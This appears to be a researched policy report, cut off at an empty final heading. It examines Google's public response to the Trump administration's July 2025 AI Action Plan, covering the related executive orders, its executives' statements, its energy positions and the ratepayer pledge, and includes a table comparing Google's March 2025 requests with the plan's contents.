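# Google's public reaction to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025

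## The AI Action Plan and Google's stake in it

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is a policy document that the Trump administration published on July 23, 2025. It sets out what federal agencies should do to speed up AI development in the United States, build the data centers and power supply that AI needs, and sell American AI abroad. The White House (2025) counted more than 90 actions in it. Google had sent the government its own proposals four months earlier, and its executives praised the plan after its release. The company had a large stake in the result because it builds AI models, rents out computing power and sells to federal agencies. It was also fighting the federal government in court over its search business during the same months.

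### How the plan came about

The plan originated in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the president's advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving this. It also told them to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump had revoked on January 20. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that conflicted with the new policy. Executive Order 14179 has remained a foundation for later policy. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order issued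 that December, cites it in its opening section.

On February 6 the National Science Foundation (2025) then asked the public what the plan should contain, in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Anyone could respond, in up to 15 pages, by March 15. The suggested topics included chips, data centers, energy, procurement, intellectual property, competition and export controls, which cover most of what Google wants from Washington. Every respondent had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse the contents "without attribution". A match between a company's request and the final plan therefore shows that the two agree, but not who supplied the idea.

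Published figures for the number of comments differ, mainly because people counted at different times. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported more than 8,700 as of March 18. A few days later, the law firm Mintz gave the figure that many later accounts repeat, in *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). Both were interim counts. In April the White House (2025) announced that OSTP had published over 10,000 comments. NITRD, the federal office that ran the process, now has 10,068 in the official archive, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, excluding duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. Individuals sent the great majority. In its analysis of the comments, the IAPP attributed only about 755 to companies, nonprofits, academics and other institutions, and found that nearly all of the more than 9,000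 individuals were worried about AI and copyright.

Google's response belongs to the smaller group. The company filed the 12-page document on March 13, two days before the deadline, as McKay reported in *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy*. In its summary, Google grouped its recommendations under three headings: invest in AI, accelerate and modernize government AI adoption, and promote pro-innovation approaches internationally.

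The finished plan appeared 181 days after the January order, on July 23. Its named authors were OSTP director Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Dean Ball, who helped draft it, described it in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* as a list of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with the money and legal powers they already had.

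### What the plan contains and whom it binds

The plan has three parts, which it calls pillars, and the official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists 30 headings across them.

The innovation pillar, the longest, covers regulation, research, the workforce and the government's own use of AI. It recommends, among other things, that agencies provide access to advanced language models, with training, to every employee whose work could benefit from them. The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. It recommends new "categorical exclusions" for data centers under the National Environmental Policy Act. These let an agency approve a class of projects without a full environmental study, on the ground that such projects do not normally do significant environmental harm. The pillar on international diplomacy and security covers selling technology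 to allies and denying it to rivals. Its main proposal for sales is that the Commerce Department gather "full-stack" export packages, which include hardware, AI models and applications, from groups of companies.

The plan's proposals are not law. Its introduction, which CNAS reprinted with comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), states that the objective is to set out "policy recommendations" that the administration can deliver. The IAPP calls the plan an advisory document with no force of law and no direct authority over government action. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, makes the same point and adds that the proposals are limited to what federal agencies can do with the tools they already have. Only Congress can pass a national privacy law, for instance, or expressly override state AI laws by statute, and the plan contains no request for Congress to do either.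 The White House announcement, however, presented the recommendations as things the administration would do in the coming weeks and months.

Three executive orders that Trump signed the same day turned parts of the plan into instructions that agencies must follow.

Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the transmission lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they depend on. A project can qualify for help in several ways, including by committing at least $500 million in capital spending. The order gave agencies ten days to identify existing environmental exclusions that could speed up construction. It told the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land and the Commerce Department to launch a financial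 support program that could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost would generally not trigger an environmental review by itself.

The export order, Executive Order 14320, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), each proposal from an industry group must combine chips and servers, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications, and must name its target countries. Packages the department selects get priority access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, but must still comply with export controls.

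Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", its developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. New contracts must then include the two principles, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and pay the cost of removing its system. A vendor can, however, satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model, and the guidance must avoid requiring disclosure of the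 model's internal parameters where practicable.

All three orders end with standard language denying private parties any right to enforce them. A company might get its permits faster because of Executive Order 14318 but could not use the order to sue a slow agency.

### What Google stood to gain or lose

Google's most immediate interest was in construction. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results on the day the plan came out, and 9to5Google (2025) quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying capital spending for 2025 would rise to about $85 billion. That was $10 billion more than previously planned, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud cranks up capex as revenue, backlog soar* (2025). Most of the money was for servers and data centers, and Alphabet still expected to be short of capacity into early 2026. The $500 million threshold in the permitting order is low by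 comparison, at about 0.6 percent of a year's spending.

Pichai attributed the increase to demand for cloud services, so the plan should not get credit for it. Federal permitting could affect how quickly the money becomes working data centers. In its March submission, Google called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. The order can address only some of the delays, because local zoning boards and state utility regulators make many of the decisions that hold up a data center, and an order to federal agencies does not bind them.

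Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and software to other organizations, had more to gain but also faced more risk. Google Cloud took in $13.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up from $10.4 billion a year earlier, and had a $106 billion backlog of contracted work. Export rules determine where it can put its chips and whom it can serve. In March, Google had objected that the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries, placed a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies (Fortune, 2025). Trump had rescinded that rule before the plan appeared. The export program offered a further benefit, since every package must include cloud services and Google can supply most of the other parts itself. It is less clear whether foreign governments will want such a package. Cameron Kerry, writing in Brookings' *What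 to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), thought an all-or-nothing American bundle could be harder to sell in countries already uneasy about depending on US technology.

Some of the plan's less noticed recommendations run against the interests of large cloud providers. The full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the long-term contracts that the biggest providers require as far beyond the budgets of most academics and many startups. It proposes a market where buyers could get computing power for shorter periods, much as traders buy commodities. Such a market could weaken the hold that companies like Google have over smaller customers, but it might also bring these companies new customers. The plan also calls for agreements giving the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. These agreements would bring cloud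 companies government business, but their other customers might have to wait.

As a developer of AI models, Google stood to gain mostly from what the government would not do. The plan contains no licensing scheme for Google's Gemini models or their competitors, and it proposes that the government test the security of the most capable systems in partnership with the companies that make them. It also recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, which might discourage states from passing strict ones. The plan does not address copyright, which affects what data Google can train on and at what price. Its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, has both advantages and drawbacks for Google. The plan supports these models partly because they free startups from dependence on closed providers, and Google is a closed provider when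 it sells access to Gemini.

The July package's plainest risk for Google was in selling to the government. The plan would enlarge that market. Besides the recommendation on employee access, it proposes a purchasing system, under the General Services Administration, that would let any agency easily choose among several models. But every model sold this way would have to meet the neutrality rule, which Axios, in *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about*, called a "time bomb" for technology companies. An Associated Press story that The Star (2025) ran as *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* listed Gemini among the products the order targeted. Federal agencies were already using Gemini for tasks such as summarizing long reports, according to the same story as it appeared in Value the Markets, and Google did not immediately respond to the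 AP's request for comment.

In February 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black, Asian and Native American men when a user asked for the American Founding Fathers, and the company took the tool down to fix it. Executive Order 14319's leading example of the problem is an unnamed "major AI model" that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Gizmodo took this as an apparent reference to Gemini, and it is hard to read it otherwise. How much the rule would affect Google depended on guidance still to come. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, pointed out that the plan objects only to "top-down" bias, whereas many of a model's leanings emerge from its training data without anyone choosing them. A developer could use that distinction as a defense if agencies accepted it.

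The plan offered Google almost nothing on antitrust, where the stakes were probably highest. In August 2024, a federal judge had ruled in a Justice Department case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The ruling on remedies was still to come when Alphabet reported its second-quarter results (Particle.news, *Alphabet Tops Q2 Estimates with AI-Fueled Cloud Growth*, 2025). A second Justice Department case, over advertising technology, had gone against the company in April 2025. Search advertising brought in $54.2 billion of Alphabet's $96.4 billion in revenue that quarter (Thurrott, *Google Revenues Up 14 Percent to $96.4 Billion*, 2025), or about 56 percent, and roughly four times as much as the cloud business.

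The recommendation in the plan closest to these cases is to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden and seek changes to any past commission orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission is separate from the Justice Department, so the review would not affect either lawsuit. When Google responded publicly to the plan, the same administration was asking judges to restructure parts of the company's business. That gave Google a motive to be courteous, but the likely benefits to its data centers and cloud sales are enough to explain its warm response.

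## What Google said about the plan

Google's two clearest public comments on the AI Action Plan came four and six weeks after its release. In August 2025 the company presented a new product for federal agencies as support for the plan, and in September Pichai told Trump at a White House dinner that the plan was "a great start". Google's executives said much more about electricity, but they made some of their best-known remarks before the plan came out on July 23, about the administration's energy policy in general.

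### Porat's speech in Pittsburgh

Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, spoke at the Pennsylvania Energy & Innovation Summit in Pittsburgh on July 15, eight days before the plan appeared. Trump also attended. In her remarks, which Google published as *Expanding energy capacity, innovation and opportunity in the AI-driven economy* (2025), she announced that the company would invest more than $25 billion over two years in data centers and AI infrastructure across the PJM region. PJM runs the country's largest electric grid, covering 13 states from Virginia to Illinois.

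Porat also announced a 20-year, $3 billion agreement with Brookfield to modernize two hydropower plants in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. She said Google would expand a grant for training electricians and offer free AI training to every small business in the state. She closed by thanking Trump for his "clear and urgent direction" that the country invest in AI infrastructure and energy.

Porat tailored the speech to its audience. She described Google's agreement to buy power from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion reactors, as support for the administration's "mandate for energy abundance", although Google had already announced the deal. Her examples, fusion and hydropower, suited a company with climate targets and would not offend a president who dislikes wind farms. She did not mention wind, solar, coal or gas. The speech shows that Google was on good terms with the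 administration and wanted to build quickly, but it does not count as a reaction to the plan.

### The week of the release

Searches turn up no Google statement on the plan from July 23 or 24, although they could easily miss a social media post or a short comment to a reporter. In March, before the plan was released, Google had offered to help make it a success.

The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 24, quotes endorsements from more than 50 companies, trade groups and think tanks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, and associations of beverage makers and realtors. Google is not among them. Its absence is weak evidence of how it viewed the plan, because Microsoft and OpenAI are missing too, and the White House may simply have collected statements that companies had already posted. The list does include trade associations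 to which Google belongs, but they were speaking for their whole membership.

Alphabet's executives could have discussed the plan on the afternoon of July 23, when they presented the company's quarterly results to investors. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025), neither the executives nor the analysts mentioned the plan or the administration. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi did refer to American politics as a source of advertising revenue, warning that the second half of 2025 would compare poorly with the 2024 election season.

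On the call, Alphabet raised its 2025 capital spending forecast to $85 billion, and Ashkenazi expected a further increase in 2026. A JPMorgan analyst asked how the company could be spending $10 billion more and still be short of capacity, and Pichai replied that new investment takes years to have an effect. If Google had thought the plan would soon ease the limits on its supply of power and data centers, this was a natural place to mention it. But companies are cautious on earnings calls, and the plan was only hours old.

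### Gemini for Government

Google's first clear public comment on the plan came on August 21, in a company post by Karen Dahut, who ran Google's business with public agencies. She announced Gemini for Government, a package of Google's AI tools for federal agencies priced at $0.47 per agency, and presented it as support for the plan.

At 47 cents per agency, Google would have received only $470 from a thousand agencies. The price may be a reference to Trump, the 47th president. The commercial value was in later sales. If agencies followed the plan's advice on employee access, the company whose tools federal workers learned first would have an advantage once agencies started paying ordinary prices. Dahut's post was therefore mostly marketing, and companies selling to a government normally refer to its policies.

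Google went ahead with the offer even though the White House budget office had until November to explain how agencies should apply the neutrality rule, and the administration's leading example of a biased model looked very much like Gemini. The company evidently thought either that it could meet the requirements or that the federal market was worth the risk of failing them.

### Pichai's "great start"

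Pichai made his comment on September 4, at a White House dinner for technology executives. Before the meal, with the press in the room, Trump invited his guests to speak in turn. The official transcript, Trump's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), records that he called on Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, his own adviser David Sacks, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin and then Pichai. Trump brought up the search lawsuit himself, saying that Google had had "a very good day yesterday".

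Earlier that week, the judge in the search case had ruled on remedies and rejected the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Pichai said he was glad it was over. Trump told him to remember that Biden had prosecuted the suit, and Pichai answered "Yes." The Justice Department filed the case in October 2020, during Trump's first term, though it went to trial under Biden. Pichai then thanked the administration for a "constructive dialogue" that had helped bring the case to some resolution. Moments later he said that the AI plan, "under your leadership", was a great start.

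Pichai's praise is very weak evidence of Google's opinion. He was sitting with the president, on camera, two days after a ruling that the government could still appeal, and a court had yet to decide what Google must do in the advertising case. Everyone else was complimentary too. Brin said it was "hugely important" that the administration was supporting AI companies instead of fighting them, and the heads of Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI all thanked Trump warmly.

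However, of the ten technology executives and founders who spoke in the opening round, only Pichai mentioned the AI Action Plan by name. He was expected to say something pleasant, but he could have thanked Trump for almost anything, as the others did. His choice of the plan suggests that Google did consider it useful. The word "start" also implies that the company wanted more, although Pichai did not say what.

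Later in the same session, Trump asked how much Google was investing, and Pichai said $250 billion in the United States over the next two years. That is $125 billion a year, well above the $85 billion that Alphabet expected to spend on capital projects worldwide in 2025. Pichai did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how much was new or whether it included the $25 billion for the PJM states. Trump had just asked Apple's Tim Cook the same question, and Cook said $600 billion. Totals that executives announce in this setting are poor evidence of what any policy has caused.

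Pichai had spoken at another White House event that day, a meeting on AI education. In *CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce* (2025), Google highlighted its recent commitment of $1 billion to education and job training in the United States and its offer of Gemini for Education to every American high school. Like the August offer to agencies, the Gemini offer matched an administration priority and put Google's product in front of many future users.

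### Fossil fuels and Google's climate targets

The sharpest criticism of Google's warmth toward the administration has been about climate. It rests mainly on a remark Porat made in late April 2025, almost three months before the plan, at the Hill & Valley Forum in Washington, a gathering of technology executives, investors and politicians. Dembicki (2025) reported the remark in August, using a video of the event, in *Google President Praised MAGA Speech Slamming 'Climate Extremist Agenda'*, an article for the climate news site DeSmog.

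Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had opened the forum with a speech attacking Silicon Valley for supporting what he called "the climate extremist agenda". He questioned long-range projections of warming, called American coal plants "incredibly clean", and said that more oil, gas and coal, with perhaps some nuclear power, would make the industry's AI plans possible. On a panel later that day, Porat called his comments "fantastic", explaining that AI needs power and that the country had underinvested in it. She added that Google and the administration agreed on the need for more nuclear power and a modern grid.

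Porat did not repeat Burgum's claims about coal or climate science, and she developed his least contentious points. But she praised the speech without reservation, and nothing in Dembicki's account suggests that she distanced herself from the rest of it. Google did not respond to Dembicki's questions.

Dembicki's stronger point is that the energy paper Porat promoted on the same panel never mentioned wind or solar. In it, Google called for a "focused, forceful, and expedited effort" to expand the capacity of the US energy system, including better use of the existing grid, new transmission lines and more trained workers. The paper asked for federal investment in geothermal energy, advanced nuclear power and natural gas with carbon capture (which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air), "among other sources". The omission is striking because Google had pledged in 2020 to run entirely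 on carbon-free energy by 2030, and its chief executive had then talked of pairing wind and solar with batteries. Google's emissions rose by nearly 50 percent between 2019 and 2024.

The most likely explanation seems to be that Google left out wind and solar when lobbying a hostile administration because it expected to lose that argument, while continuing to buy both. That does not answer Google's critics, who object that a large and influential buyer of clean power stopped defending it in public. The silence was more noticeable because the plan promises to "reject radical climate dogma". Pichai neither endorsed that passage nor objected to it when he offered praise in September, since he did not discuss any part of the plan.

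### The ratepayer pledge

By early 2026 the politics of data centers had shifted from how quickly companies could build them to who would pay for the electricity. Trump proposed an answer in his State of the Union address in February, and on March 4 Google signed it at the White House, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Companies that join the Ratepayer Protection Pledge make five commitments, which Trump listed at the ceremony, as the official transcript of Trump's *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) records:

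- They will supply or pay for all the power their AI projects need, adding new generation where possible.
- They will cover the cost of the upgrades to power delivery that their demand requires.
- They will negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for capacity set aside for them even if they do not use it.
- They will invest in jobs and training in the places where they build.
- They will make backup power available to local grids when supplies run short.

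Trump said companies that built their own power plants would get approvals within two to four weeks. He excluded wind power, which he called worthless.

Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, traced the pledge back to the AI Action Plan and said the idea had been a focal point of Trump's speech at the plan's release. Google did not make that connection in its own announcement. Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of data center energy, wrote in *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) that energy was "the biggest constraint to growth", which is nearly what the company had told OSTP a year earlier. At the ceremony, Porat thanked Trump for all he was doing to secure American leadership in AI. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), another list of endorsements, this time quotes her as saying that the pledge affirms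 Google's "long-held commitment" to affordable energy.

"Long-held" is a fair description, since the pledge required little of Google that was new. Corio promised that the company would pay for all the power its data centers use and for any new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth". The arrangements she cited were already in place. One, dating from early 2025, makes large users guarantee funding for the power plants and lines that serve them. Another, from 2024, is a special rate meant to keep the cost of serving Google off other customers' bills. Google was also about to complete its purchase of Intersect Power, which Porat said would let it build data centers next to new power plants, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech firms sign Trump pledge to have data centers pay*. Google also stood to gain a lot from faster permits.

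It is doubtful that the pledge protects anyone else. In a statement on the day of the signing, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the voluntary promise "vague and largely meaningless" and argued that companies could opt out or hide the true effects of their projects. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that experts on energy markets did not expect it to shield ordinary customers. Corio's wording shows one difficulty, because when many users share a grid, a utility and a data center owner can disagree for years about which costs the data center "directly" caused. A new buyer that pays its own bill in full can also push up the market price for everyone.

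Within three weeks of the signing, Porat sounded less satisfied. "We are concerned that we are not full throttle on energy," she told the CERAWeek energy conference in Houston on March 23, as Kearney (2026) reported in *US needs more energy development to power AI, Google president says*. She added that the country would have to embrace every source of energy, according to a longer version of the story in Mining Weekly.

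ITPro reasonably took this as a step away from Google's climate goals, since an appeal for all sources includes gas, and data centers were already driving up the use of gas for electricity. But "every source" also includes wind and solar, and by then Trump had canceled grants, permits and tax breaks for both (Fortune, 2026). Supporters of renewable energy say wind and solar projects are cheaper and quicker to build than gas or nuclear plants. A company that wanted every source at full throttle would object to those cancellations. If Porat meant to criticize the administration, she did it so gently that both sides of the energy debate could agree with her, and in Kearney's report she does not blame anyone.

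The shortage she described continues. On July 23, 2026, a year after the plan's release, Trump promoted the pledge again in remarks at the Environmental Protection Agency, which Senate Democrats (2026) published in transcript, and expanded it to more companies. The same day, PBS reported, the White House was complaining that PJM could not guarantee enough electricity at reasonable prices. In Pittsburgh, Google had promised to spend its $25 billion in PJM's territory.

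## What Google asked for and what the plan contained

The AI Action Plan gave Google most of what it requested on permitting, research computing and government testing of frontier models (the most capable AI systems at a given time). Google got less than it wanted on state laws and export controls, and nothing on copyright, patents or skilled immigration. The plan contradicted Google's advice on one point of federal purchasing. The table compares the main requests in Google's March submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), with the plan's text. Some paragraphs of the submission contain several requests, so another reader might divide them differently.

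| Google's request in March 2025 | What the plan contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permitting for energy and data centers | Environmental exemptions, faster reviews, federal land | Met |
| Transmission reform and closer links between regional grids | Upgrades to existing lines only | Partly met |
| Better use of the existing grid | Grid management technology, flexible use by large customers | Met |
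| Training in the building trades | Apprenticeships and skill standards | Met |
| Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | Funding pressure on states | Partly met |
| Protection for fair use in AI training | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Export controls that burden US companies less | Export promotion, but also new controls | Partly met |
| Computing power and data for researchers | Shared computing, datasets, work with national labs | Met |
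| Government testing of frontier models with industry | Testing for national security risks | Met |
| Foreign acceptance of US test results | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Easier hiring of skilled foreigners | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Wider access to patent review | Nothing | Unanswered |
| Simpler purchasing from several vendors | A shared system for choosing among models | Partly met |
| No special purchasing rules for AI | The neutrality rule | Contradicted |

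### Energy and permitting

Google put energy first in its submission. It cited a projection that AI data centers' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and warned that American infrastructure and permitting looked inadequate to meet that growth.

The plan went furthest on permitting, where it was more specific than Google's general request for reform. Besides the new categorical exclusions for data centers, it recommended extending FAST-41, a federal process that speeds up reviews of large projects, to all eligible data centers and the energy projects that serve them. It proposed considering a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let developers build without first notifying the government. It also proposed cutting back rules under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws. Agencies with large landholdings would look for sites for data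 centers and power plants. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) read the recommendations as an effort to eliminate environmental reviews of data centers or greatly reduce their burden.

Google was more specific in its May 2025 energy paper. *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (Porat, Kurian and colleagues, 2025) asked Congress to expand exclusions from environmental review for advanced nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon capture. The plan's new exclusions are for data centers. That difference matters because a data center with quick approval still needs electricity, and the paper put the average time for a full environmental impact statement at three years. The plan's FAST-41 proposal would help some power projects, but it is a smaller change than Google wanted.

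The largest gap between Google's requests and the plan is in transmission. The plan recommends upgrading existing power lines to carry more electricity. It contains no proposal for building new long-distance lines or deciding who pays for them, although Google estimated in its paper that planning and permitting a large line can take a decade or more. Much of the reason is legal, since a new interstate line needs approval from the utility commission of every state it crosses, and federal agencies cannot waive that requirement. Google had backed the transmission provisions of a bipartisan 2024 bill that would have standardized how states share the costs. Ten of the paper's 14 numbered proposals on generation and the grid call for action by Congress, while the plan covers only what agencies could do alone. The July permitting order does cover transmission lines for data centers, so "partly met"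 seems fair.

The two documents are similar in how they would use the existing grid. Google wanted utilities to adopt technologies that let existing lines carry more power, which studies cited in its paper estimated could free up to 100 gigawatts of transmission capacity. The plan supports such technologies. It also recommends investigating ways for large customers to manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. Google already does this by shifting some of its data centers' consumption, but it asked for a voluntary system with incentives. The plan doesn't specify whether participation would be voluntary, which matters to Google because it might have to slow down its computers.

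Google's paper and the plan agree just as closely on training. According to the paper, nearly 10,000 American electricians retire or change careers each year, while only about 7,000 people enter the trade. The plan lists electricians among the workers that AI infrastructure needs and recommends more registered apprenticeships and training programs that employers help design.

Google and the administration differed more over where the power should come from. The plan would prioritize grid connections for "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed, such as gas, coal and nuclear plants. It also favors enhanced geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion, all of which Google supports. But Google had paired natural gas with carbon capture, and had asked Congress to keep tax credits for carbon capture and low-carbon generation. The plan mentions neither carbon capture nor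 those credits. It recommends preventing the "premature decommissioning" of important power plants, and the permitting order covers coal power equipment as well as gas turbines and geothermal equipment, according to Mondaq.

One sentence in Google's paper supports "mature variable energy technologies" that are already waiting to connect to the grid, which must mean mainly wind and solar. Those projects could wait longer if dispatchable plants go to the front of the line, so the plan's preference conflicts with something Google wanted. However, Google stated this so quietly that officials could easily have overlooked it.

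### State laws

Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models, so that federal law would override them. It argued that the federal government should set such rules and that a patchwork of state laws would slow AI development. It also wanted a national approach to privacy, which the plan does not address.

The administration could not preempt state laws by publishing a plan, and Congress had just refused to preempt them. FedScoop noted that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier in July to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. The plan instead recommends that the White House budget office work with agencies to limit AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the funding less effective. It also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI laws interfere with the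 commission's duties.

This pressure is weaker than preemption but broader. It could apply to any AI rule that officials consider burdensome, whereas Google had concentrated on frontier models. Under the same passage, states keep the right to pass "prudent laws," a term it does not define. Forrester analyst Alla Valente told TechTarget it was unclear which funds were at stake. A state that receives little federal money for AI would have little reason to change its laws.

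When Trump launched the plan, he went further than its text by calling for "one common-sense federal standard that supersedes all states" (Michigan Public, *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race*, 2025). That was close to Google's position, but such a standard still required a statute. In December 2025 Trump signed the order on a national AI policy framework, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following month the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing with OSTP director Michael Kratsios on carrying out the plan, and its list of questions included what further legislation Congress should pass.

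In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft House bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), making it a temporary version of what Google requested. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stricter draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Google had asked in March 2025 for regulators to intervene directly only where demonstrably necessary, so preemption on those terms could bring more federal intervention than it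 expected.

None of this had ended the patchwork of state AI laws by December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the midterm elections, Smith (2026) thought the new Congress could bring a federal standard but expected differing state laws to persist.

### Copyright, patents and immigration

On copyright, Google mainly wanted to keep existing exceptions such as fair use, which allows some uses of protected works without permission. It called fair use critical to AI training and said such exceptions let developers avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners "without significantly impacting rightsholders". Many rightsholders strongly disagree, and some have sued AI companies.

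The plan takes no position on copyright. Publishers Weekly (2025) found that it mentions intellectual property only once, in a passage about protecting American AI companies from security threats. The Association of American Publishers, which had talked with the administration during the drafting, was pleased that the plan did not weaken copyright.

Later that day Trump took Google's side in his launch speech. He said no one could run a successful AI program while paying for every article or book it learned from, and that AI must be able to use this knowledge "without going through the complexity of contract negotiations". His words, transcribed in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI (excerpt)*, were close to Google's own complaint about negotiations. But his support did not change policy, and Publishers Weekly reported that officials then told Politico that courts should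 decide the matter. This was a minor defeat for Google because it could still argue fair use in court, but the legal risk remained.

Google also wanted to preserve access to Inter Partes Review, a procedure in which the Patent and Trademark Office reconsiders whether a patent it has granted is valid. It cited a study suggesting an error rate of nearly 40 percent for software-related patents, and objected that the office was turning down good requests for review on discretionary grounds. Google presented this partly as a way to stop foreign companies, including Chinese ones, from using bad patents to block American AI, but any company that often has to defend itself against patent claims would benefit, whoever owned the patents.

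Google also asked agencies to use their existing immigration powers to help companies recruit and keep foreign experts in AI, robotics and quantum computing. The plan discusses at length how to train Americans but does not mention visas. Agencies could have acted on both requests without Congress, so the legal limits that explain the gap on transmission do not explain these omissions. The immigration request was more likely left out for political reasons, since the administration had made American workers a central theme of the plan.

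### Export controls

Trump had already rescinded the AI diffusion rule, Google's main grievance about exports. The plan's export packages also served the company's interest in foreign markets. Google had also asked for faster licensing and for more resources and better technology at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls.

The plan contains nothing on faster licensing. It recommends stronger enforcement, which Google had supported in principle, including closer monitoring of where advanced chips end up and possible use of features that verify a chip's location. It would also add controls on components of chipmaking machines and press allies to adopt matching restrictions, possibly by threatening tariffs. Most of these measures would affect companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, but location checks could also affect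 a cloud company that runs advanced chips in other countries. Google had wanted controls that avoided "undue competitive disadvantages" for American companies, and the plan did not make clear how much weight officials would give that aim.

### Research computing and model testing

Google's requests on research were easy for the administration to accept. The company wanted scientists to have more computing power, good datasets and advanced models, and more partnerships with national laboratories. The plan supports the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing and data, and recommends that technology companies contribute to it. It also proposes automated laboratories and the release of more scientific data. Google had also asked for significantly more investment, but it is less certain that the plan meets this request, because it sets spending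 priorities without proposing amounts.

The plan also matched Google's position on testing frontier models. Google had urged the Commerce Department to lead voluntary evaluations of risks in which the government has special expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan gives this work to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in partnership with developers. Google had also asked for more sharing of information about AI security threats, and the plan proposes a center for this.

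More ambitiously, Google proposed that a company test a model once with its home government and that other countries accept the result instead of requiring their own tests. This could save Google a lot of trouble in foreign markets, but the plan does not include it. The plan does call for American diplomats to oppose burdensome AI rules in international bodies, which overlaps with Google's request for help against foreign regulation.

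The administration later secured promises that were in neither document. On September 29, 2026, Google and five other companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president presented the approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

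The signatories met officials on December 3 and agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. An independent committee of each board will also "aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Google had asked in March 2025 for help building a private market for AI evaluation, but not for auditors to examine its own controls. The accord is voluntary, as Google preferred, but that may change because the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

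### Purchasing and the neutrality rule

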